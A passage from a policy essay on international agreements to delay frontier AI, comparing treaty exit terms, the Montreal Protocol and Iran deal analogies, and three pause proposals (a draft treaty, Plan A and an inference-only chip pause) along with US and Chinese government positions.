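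These doubts weaken the threat, but a very large loss can deter a violator even if it considers retaliation unlikely. If a violation would bring a gain of 100, retaliation would bring a loss of 1,000, and the chance of detection is 90%, then a chance of retaliation just over 11% is enough to deter. If the violator thinks the chance is only 5%, its expected loss is 45, less than the gain. A trade penalty of 150 that it considers 90% likely would deter it better, because the expected loss is about 120. However, if a successful breakout could bring permanent dominance, the gain may be many times 100, and neither penalty may be enough.

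Davidson suggests that AI systems could detect violations and bomb the data centres without human approval. Rivals would then have less reason to doubt that a violation would lead to an attack, but a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. The system would need an error rate far below that of any inspection method tested so far.

The arrangement becomes harder to design with more countries. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres near the United States and the rest near China, neither the United States nor China could stop it without the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign states with their own interests. He also doubts that making everyone's data centres vulnerable would necessarily make the agreement stable. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan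 says it describes the mutual threat in detail but includes no procedures for making decisions. In a dispute over ambiguous evidence, each government would have to decide alone, perhaps within hours, whether a violation justified destruction on this scale.

### Expiry and withdrawal

A state that no longer wants an agreement can usually leave it legally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment. These terms mainly cover how one party may leave, and none sets out conditions that would end the whole treaty.

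| Treaty | How it could end or a party could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years' notice after a minimum term | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
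| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year's notice after four years | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year's notice after three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

Leaving out the exit clause would not necessarily keep states in the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty without one, but makes exceptions, including one for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example of such a change is an outside country coming close to building more advanced AI than the members have. A strict ban on leaving might also discourage states from joining, or encourage them to cheat secretly. An announced departure is usually better for the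 other parties than secret cheating, because they know when to respond.

Finke proposes that the restrictions last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

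Finke bases the notice period on the possibility that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members giving four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead. About 72% of the agreements in a sample of 86 had longer notice periods. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

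Four months' notice may be too short for the members that stay. In Gan's main example, monitoring deters a rival at an acceptable price only if the other country has at least 6.89 months to respond. The notice period would add to that response time only if the departing state kept obeying the limits and admitting inspectors until its last day. Even then, it could use those months to prepare its data and staff for a large training run.

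A fixed end date also has drawbacks. Finke warns that companies that expect no extension will use the last months to prepare for faster development, and that anyone who wants to influence the decision on extension will know when to lobby. But a party gains little from a secret breakout shortly before the end, because the others will soon resume development anyway.

Exit terms have little effect if a state that leaves faces no consequences. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that other countries have never universally recognised that withdrawal. The UN imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons. Under an AI agreement, penalties imposed three years after a withdrawal would almost certainly come too late.

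### The Montreal Protocol and the Iran deal

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out. The 1987 agreement phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required its parties to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-parties in 1993. It also restricted trade in products containing them, such as refrigerators.

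These measures became stronger as more countries joined. Suppose a country outside the agreement gains 100 by continuing to make CFCs, but loses 8 in trade for every partner that joins. If ten partners have joined, it loses 80 and stays out, but if 13 have joined, it loses 104 and does better to join. Developing countries also received ten more years to comply and money from a special fund. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The economist Scott Barrett, whom Gan cites, argues that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply.

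The protocol also survived a serious violation. Countries were supposed to stop producing the chemical CFC-11 by 2010, but its emissions rose after 2012. Atmospheric scientists reported the increase in 2018, and they and others traced much of it to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The response took years, which was fast enough because the ozone layer changes slowly, but a response to an AI breakout might have to come within months.

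An AI agreement could copy the trade measures by allowing members to sell advanced chips, chip-making machines and access to frontier models only to other members. This would put great pressure on most countries, because so few companies make the chips. It would put less pressure on the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, and the least on China if it could make enough advanced chips itself. Countries also gave up little by phasing out CFCs, because manufacturers developed substitutes, while a state that stops AI development may believe it is giving up economic and military dominance.

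The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had thorough inspections but did less to keep parties from leaving. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The US government estimated that these limits and a cut in centrifuges lengthened the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

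Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 the United States left the deal anyway and restored its sanctions. European governments wanted to save the deal, but many European companies left Iran because they feared losing access to the American market. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days.

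If Iran violated the Iran nuclear deal, another party could restore UN sanctions, and no veto could stop this. The United States faced no comparable penalty. Everyone could see that it had left, but the other parties could impose almost no loss in return. The deal was also never a ratified treaty, so a new president could leave it easily. Ratification might not have prevented this, since President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

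An AI agreement would therefore need penalties that the United States and China could each impose on the other, and benefits that each would lose by leaving. Iran complied with its nuclear deal for about three and a half years after it took effect in January 2016, and an AI agreement without such penalties and benefits might last no longer. By the reasoning used for a 12-month pause, an agreement of that length could delay AI by up to three and a half years if it froze both chips and methods. If both kept improving, capabilities due after its collapse would arrive only about two months late.

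## What a complete agreement would contain

Three published proposals each try to block every way a delay could end up short. All of them require the United States and China to take part, but they restrict different things. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute limits training runs and research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts before development stops. The hardwired pause, a proposal from October 2026, changes which chips factories make.

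### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until developers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Their treaty, which some writers call Plan S, would create an executive council of the United States and China that could later admit other powerful states. A small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed.

Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could go on using existing models. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about four and five times as much compute as the cap would allow. Scher and colleagues prefer a low cap because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap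 too high could be disastrous.

The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would finish a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but a run of 10²⁴ would take them two years, so a single small cluster couldn't break the main ban quickly. A hundred such clusters working together perfectly could finish the larger run in a week, which is one reason the treaty would ban research that makes violations harder to detect. It would also ban research on better algorithms that would bring superintelligence closer.

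Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once, so they describe stages that lead from today's situation to the full treaty. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could replace some of that access and let owners use their chips for more purposes.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Gan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Summaries of the plan differ because the agreement and the pause begin in different years. Semafor describes a temporary pause, while *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a ban on runaway intelligence explosions,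 in which AI rapidly improves itself.

In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040, although the pause lasts only five. But if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2035, the same plan would delay it by five years.

During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. Each country opens its research to the other. Compute keeps growing, which would make a later breakout faster. If one country breaks out, the other can destroy its data centres in response.

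Plan A permits much more capable AI than the draft treaty does, so a violator would have less work left to do. Gan adds a condition for two countries with equally capable AI. A violator would take the lead immediately, and its rival would have to respond before that lead became decisive. The agreement holds only if a lead shorter than the critical window, which is 6.89 months in Gan's main example, would not be decisive. If a three-month lead were decisive, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a violation would outweigh the agreement's benefits. Nobody knows how long a lead must be to be decisive, but the length would probably shrink as each country's compute grew.

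### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a pause of about ten years on training frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus).

Most of today's AI chips can both train models and run them. A chip runs a model by passing data through it once for each piece of the answer. To train the model, the chip must also work backwards to calculate how each numerical setting should change, and then change it. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. In the strictest version, the factory builds an approved model's settings into the circuits, so nobody can change them.

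Simple chips of this kind already exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports that the company Taalas built a chip around a small version of Llama 3.1, and that the chip produces up to 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. It also cites reports that the chipmaker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. These chips are a poor investment while better models appear every few months. Three of the proposal's authors argue in Mint, an Indian newspaper, that a pause would make them more attractive because their models would stay up to date.

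Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register the existing ones and check that their owners used them only for inference. Fithian expects registration to be feasible because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to deduct its cost. Owners would give up the registered chips as inference-only chips became available. Some training chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers would declare their work and do it openly.

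The plan relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced chips. ASML's most advanced machines depend on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A violator would also need a lot of hardware. According to Fithian, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months.

According to the paper, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a violator would need only about 400 chips to repeat the Astra run after five years, and two after ten. Even if inspectors could reliably find any cluster of 1,000 chips, efficiency could rise no more than 1.6-fold a year for the pause to last ten years. The phase-out would slow research by leaving fewer chips for experiments, but many past innovations needed only eight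 chips.

### How the proposals compare

| Route to a short delay | Draft treaty | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close follower | Covers the US and China first, then nearly all states through benefits or sanctions | Covers the US and China | Covers the US and China; most other states must import their chips |
| Better methods | Very low cap and a ban on dangerous research | International body decides which new methods companies may use | Fewer chips for experiments |
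| Stored progress | Few new methods, but chips can accumulate | Chips and forbidden methods both accumulate | Training chips disappear, but methods can accumulate |
| Hidden violations | Monitored sites, interviews and whistleblowers | Declared chips, audited clusters and open research | Chip register and factory controls; monitoring of old chips until they are gone |
| Penalties and exits | Sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects | Destruction of data centres | Loss of future cooperation |

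The hardwired pause deals best with stored progress, because once the phase-out is complete, a state that leaves the agreement has to make new chips before it can start a large training run.

Figures in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* allow a rough estimate of how long a breakout would take in China. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model, and Huawei expected to make 750,000 in 2026. If every chip went to a single project, making 200,000 would take a little over three months. Training would take another four to six months, for a total of seven to nine, plus the time to convert the factories. By the test in Gan's main example, this is just long enough for monitoring to be worthwhile.

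The weakness of the hardwired pause is its penalties. According to the proposal, the parties would be playing a repeated game, so a state that cheats may lose more from the end of cooperation than it gains at first. But if the first state to build superintelligence gained permanent dominance, it might not care about losing future cooperation. Governments could combine inference-only chips with the draft treaty's sanctions and research limits, which would leave fewer ways around a pause than any of the three proposals does alone.

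Even then, developers could get more out of existing models by using more compute for inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this can bring models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to frontier performance, and calls it the dominant way of producing frontier capabilities today. Building a model into a chip prevents changes to the model but doesn't stop it from reasoning for longer, so cheap inference-only chips could raise capabilities during a pause. Nobody has measured how far this could go without new training.

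### Removing one component at a time

Suppose an agreement had the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, full participation, chip controls, research limits, inspections, penalties and exit terms. Removing any one of these would reopen at least one route to further AI progress, but the length of the remaining delay would depend greatly on which one was removed.

Without China's participation, the delay would again depend on how far behind the closest follower is. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would delay AI by about six months, while other estimates are a year or more. If only the United States and China took part, the delay would probably be a couple of years.

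Without chip controls, inspectors would not know how many chips each state had or where they were. A state could secretly violate the agreement by training on a hidden cluster. With 100,000 hidden chips, it could repeat a training run like Astra's in half a year. A state could also keep buying chips for inference and use them for training when the agreement ended.

Without research limits, better methods would eventually let developers build a dangerous model legally. The Astra run used very roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, if its chips were about as fast as H100s. Suppose the first dangerous model would need ten times as much compute, which is 10,000 times the cap, and that compute would grow fivefold a year without a treaty. The net delay would then be about seven and a half years if training became three times as efficient each year, three and a half years if it became ten times as efficient, and just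 under two years if it became sixty times as efficient. AI-run research could shorten all three delays.

This is still much longer than a few months, because the cap is so low, but it is far short of the decades that Scher and colleagues want. For the cap to last 20 years, efficiency could rise by no more than about 1.6-fold a year. The treaty could therefore work without research limits for the first few years, but not for decades.

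Without inspections, secret violations would be the fastest route to advanced AI, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that they can stay hidden for years. Penalties would do little to deter a state that expects to escape detection.

Without penalties, a state could violate the agreement openly. Inspections would still let the other parties resume development in time, but resuming would end the delay.

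Without exit terms, a party could prepare in secret and leave as soon as it was ready. This would matter most under Plan A, where a departing state would have very capable models and large numbers of chips. It would matter less under the hardwired pause, where making new chips would itself give the others several months' warning.

These six components might not be enough if someone had already trained a dangerous model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that authorities may then also have to restrict inference, for example to prevent AI from doing uncontrolled research. The draft treaty leaves most inference unrestricted, on the assumption that existing models are still safe enough to use.

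### Preparing now and acting later

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to prepare for a slowdown now but carry it out only if AI research crosses specified danger thresholds. It finds it plausible that companies will automate their research but is less sure how much this would speed up progress. METR's simple forecasting model predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities have been rising faster since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's data showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

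Under the institute's plan, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move staff and compute from that research to safety work, defences against misuse, or new uses for existing models. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

The institute's 23 recommendations are meant to be useful even if the danger never appears. They must concern only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and have little downside if the fears prove wrong. They must not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

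Many of the recommendations are to build tools that a treaty needs. A consortium of government and industry would develop verification technology and build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI, would get at least $84 million a year. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* puts CAISI's current funding at $10 million.

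Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare before deciding. But preparation alone produces no net delay, and preparing first works only if governments notice the danger early enough.

Suppose governments need 12 months to put restrictions into effect and want them in place before AI can complete research projects that take a person 30 days. The institute says that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months. At that rate, governments would have to start when AI could complete nine-day projects. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites Anthropic's figure of about four months for the doubling time. At that rate, governments would have to start before AI could complete four-day projects. If they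 waited for clear evidence that AI could do month-long projects, the restrictions would come a year too late.

The AI Futures Project would have the United States act before reaching an agreement. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the United States could delay an intelligence explosion by about a year if, from January 2027, it capped capabilities research at 15% of each company's compute. They would use that year to negotiate Plan A or the draft treaty. Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

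The disagreement is partly about how early evidence of danger will appear. Someone who thinks the danger will be visible well in advance can wait until a threshold is reached, while someone who expects progress to accelerate suddenly has more reason to slow down before the tools are ready.

### Steps that keep restraint possible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

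| How hard to reverse | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep improving |
| Almost impossible | New kinds of AI, or more inference, make training caps ineffective |
| Almost impossible | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Almost impossible | Someone releases such a model |
| Almost impossible | Someone releases AI that operates autonomously |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips |
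| Difficult | Governments lose track of new chip production |
| Difficult | Distributed training becomes practical for dangerous models |
| Difficult | Research restrictions fail |
| Difficult | Society comes to depend on AI and supports it |
| Difficult | The geopolitical situation changes |
| Reversible | Operators find ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Reversible | AI companies gain political influence |
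| Reversible | States refuse international inspections |
| Reversible | Deterrence and enforcement are too weak |

Eight of the other 14 could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. Other states could never be sure every copy of such a model had been deleted, because even the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

The ratings are Barnett's judgments, but they suggest what governments should do first. A state that refuses inspectors today may accept them after an accident, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments should therefore start by protecting the most capable models from theft and finding out which models are too dangerous to release. They should also register chips while a few large data centres hold most of the computing power. Barnett thinks governments could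 keep their options open at relatively small cost today.

The Institute for Progress supports several of these steps, including better security for models and records of where American chips go. But none of its 23 recommendations restricts research into better training methods, and Barnett considers progress in those methods almost impossible to reverse. So the conditional approach may keep control of hardware possible while a dangerous model needs less and less hardware.

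The institute also wants tighter export controls on chips and chip-making machines to extend the American lead, but these could make a treaty harder. Transformer favours chip controls too but concedes that they encourage China to build its own supply chain. If China succeeds, the hardwired pause will lose its main advantage, and inspectors will have to watch more factories.

### Objections and replies

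The draft treaty would give governments the power to monitor AI chips everywhere and question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power, but think the risk is smaller than on the current path. The hardwired pause could give the developers of approved models a protected monopoly for ten years, and the proposal acknowledges that regulators would have to stop them from exploiting it. Industry control would not solve the problem. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

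Supporters of restrictions reply that unrestricted AI could concentrate power even more than restrictions would. The Institute for Progress warns that a company that automated its research might keep models far stronger than those available to the public. This is a good reply to someone who wants no regulation, but it does not show that every restriction is necessary. The danger of abuse is a stronger objection to research limits than to factory inspections, because research limits require authority over thousands of people rather than a few companies. A treaty with a very low cap could postpone research limits for a few years.

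A long pause would also delay new medicines and economic growth. Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group's members are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. In Plan A, economic output still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Plan A presents these figures as part of a possible scenario, which is not evidence that it would happen. The draft treaty would delay medicines and growth much more, because it would stop new frontier models altogether, possibly for decades.

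Whether a delay is worth the lives lost to it depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose stronger AI would save two million lives a year. A ten-year delay would then lead to 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of a world population of eight billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Scher and colleagues, who say many experts put that probability at around 10%, would consider this an easy standard to meet. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that the extra time would not reduce it, would reach the opposite conclusion.

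American critics also fear that China would gain, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. But all three proposals also bind China, which has little hardware to cheat with. Fithian says that China has fewer AI chips than OpenAI. Liang told investors that Huawei could supply only 16,000 of the 200,000 chips he needed, and he expects the shortage to last at least three years. The United States may therefore have more bargaining power now than it will after China builds up its own chip production.

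China might object for the same reason, since a freeze on chip production could make its disadvantage permanent. The hardwired pause would require American companies to give up far more training chips than Chinese companies would. But the inference-only chips that replaced them would still come mostly from suppliers in the United States and allied countries. An agreement might have to guarantee China a share of those chips to be worth joining for China.

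Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and Holliday thinks this may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause. Investors would probably resist too. Although nobody had imposed any restrictions, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, Intel's fell 6%, and shares of SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11% on the first trading day after Amodei's first essay, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But one analyst expected a pause to have little effect on AI companies' growth, because they could keep selling their existing models.

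Voters may be more willing than investors to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of Americans, including at least half of each party's supporters, said AI was developing too fast, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. But this does not mean they would support inspections by China or accept losses in their pension funds.

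*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on this scale before. If political will does change, it would help to have a plan ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes one that needs little new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies and could read their messages, code and computing records through monitoring systems the companies already use. Governments could start these inspections much sooner than they could replace the world's chips, but companies would have to reveal many of their secrets to a rival country.

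### Where the US and Chinese governments stand

Neither government has accepted anything close to these proposals. According to Nautilus, both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. The L.A. Times reported that he considered existing law sufficient because it already bans dangerous technologies and punishes companies for the damage their products cause. He also said the United States had to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. The White House accord he signed with six companies later that month is voluntary.

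In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not limit ordinary AI progress or impose any obligations on China. The same week, the head of CAISI resigned after three months in the job.

China has shown more interest in international institutions than in stopping development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which would also help poorer countries use the technology. But according to ModelTalk, the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot kept developing new models while Americans debated a slowdown.

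The two governments have agreed on one specific limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no inspections and no requirement that either country give up an AI model or a chip.

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

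The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use this dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. The two governments could do both without first agreeing to slow down.
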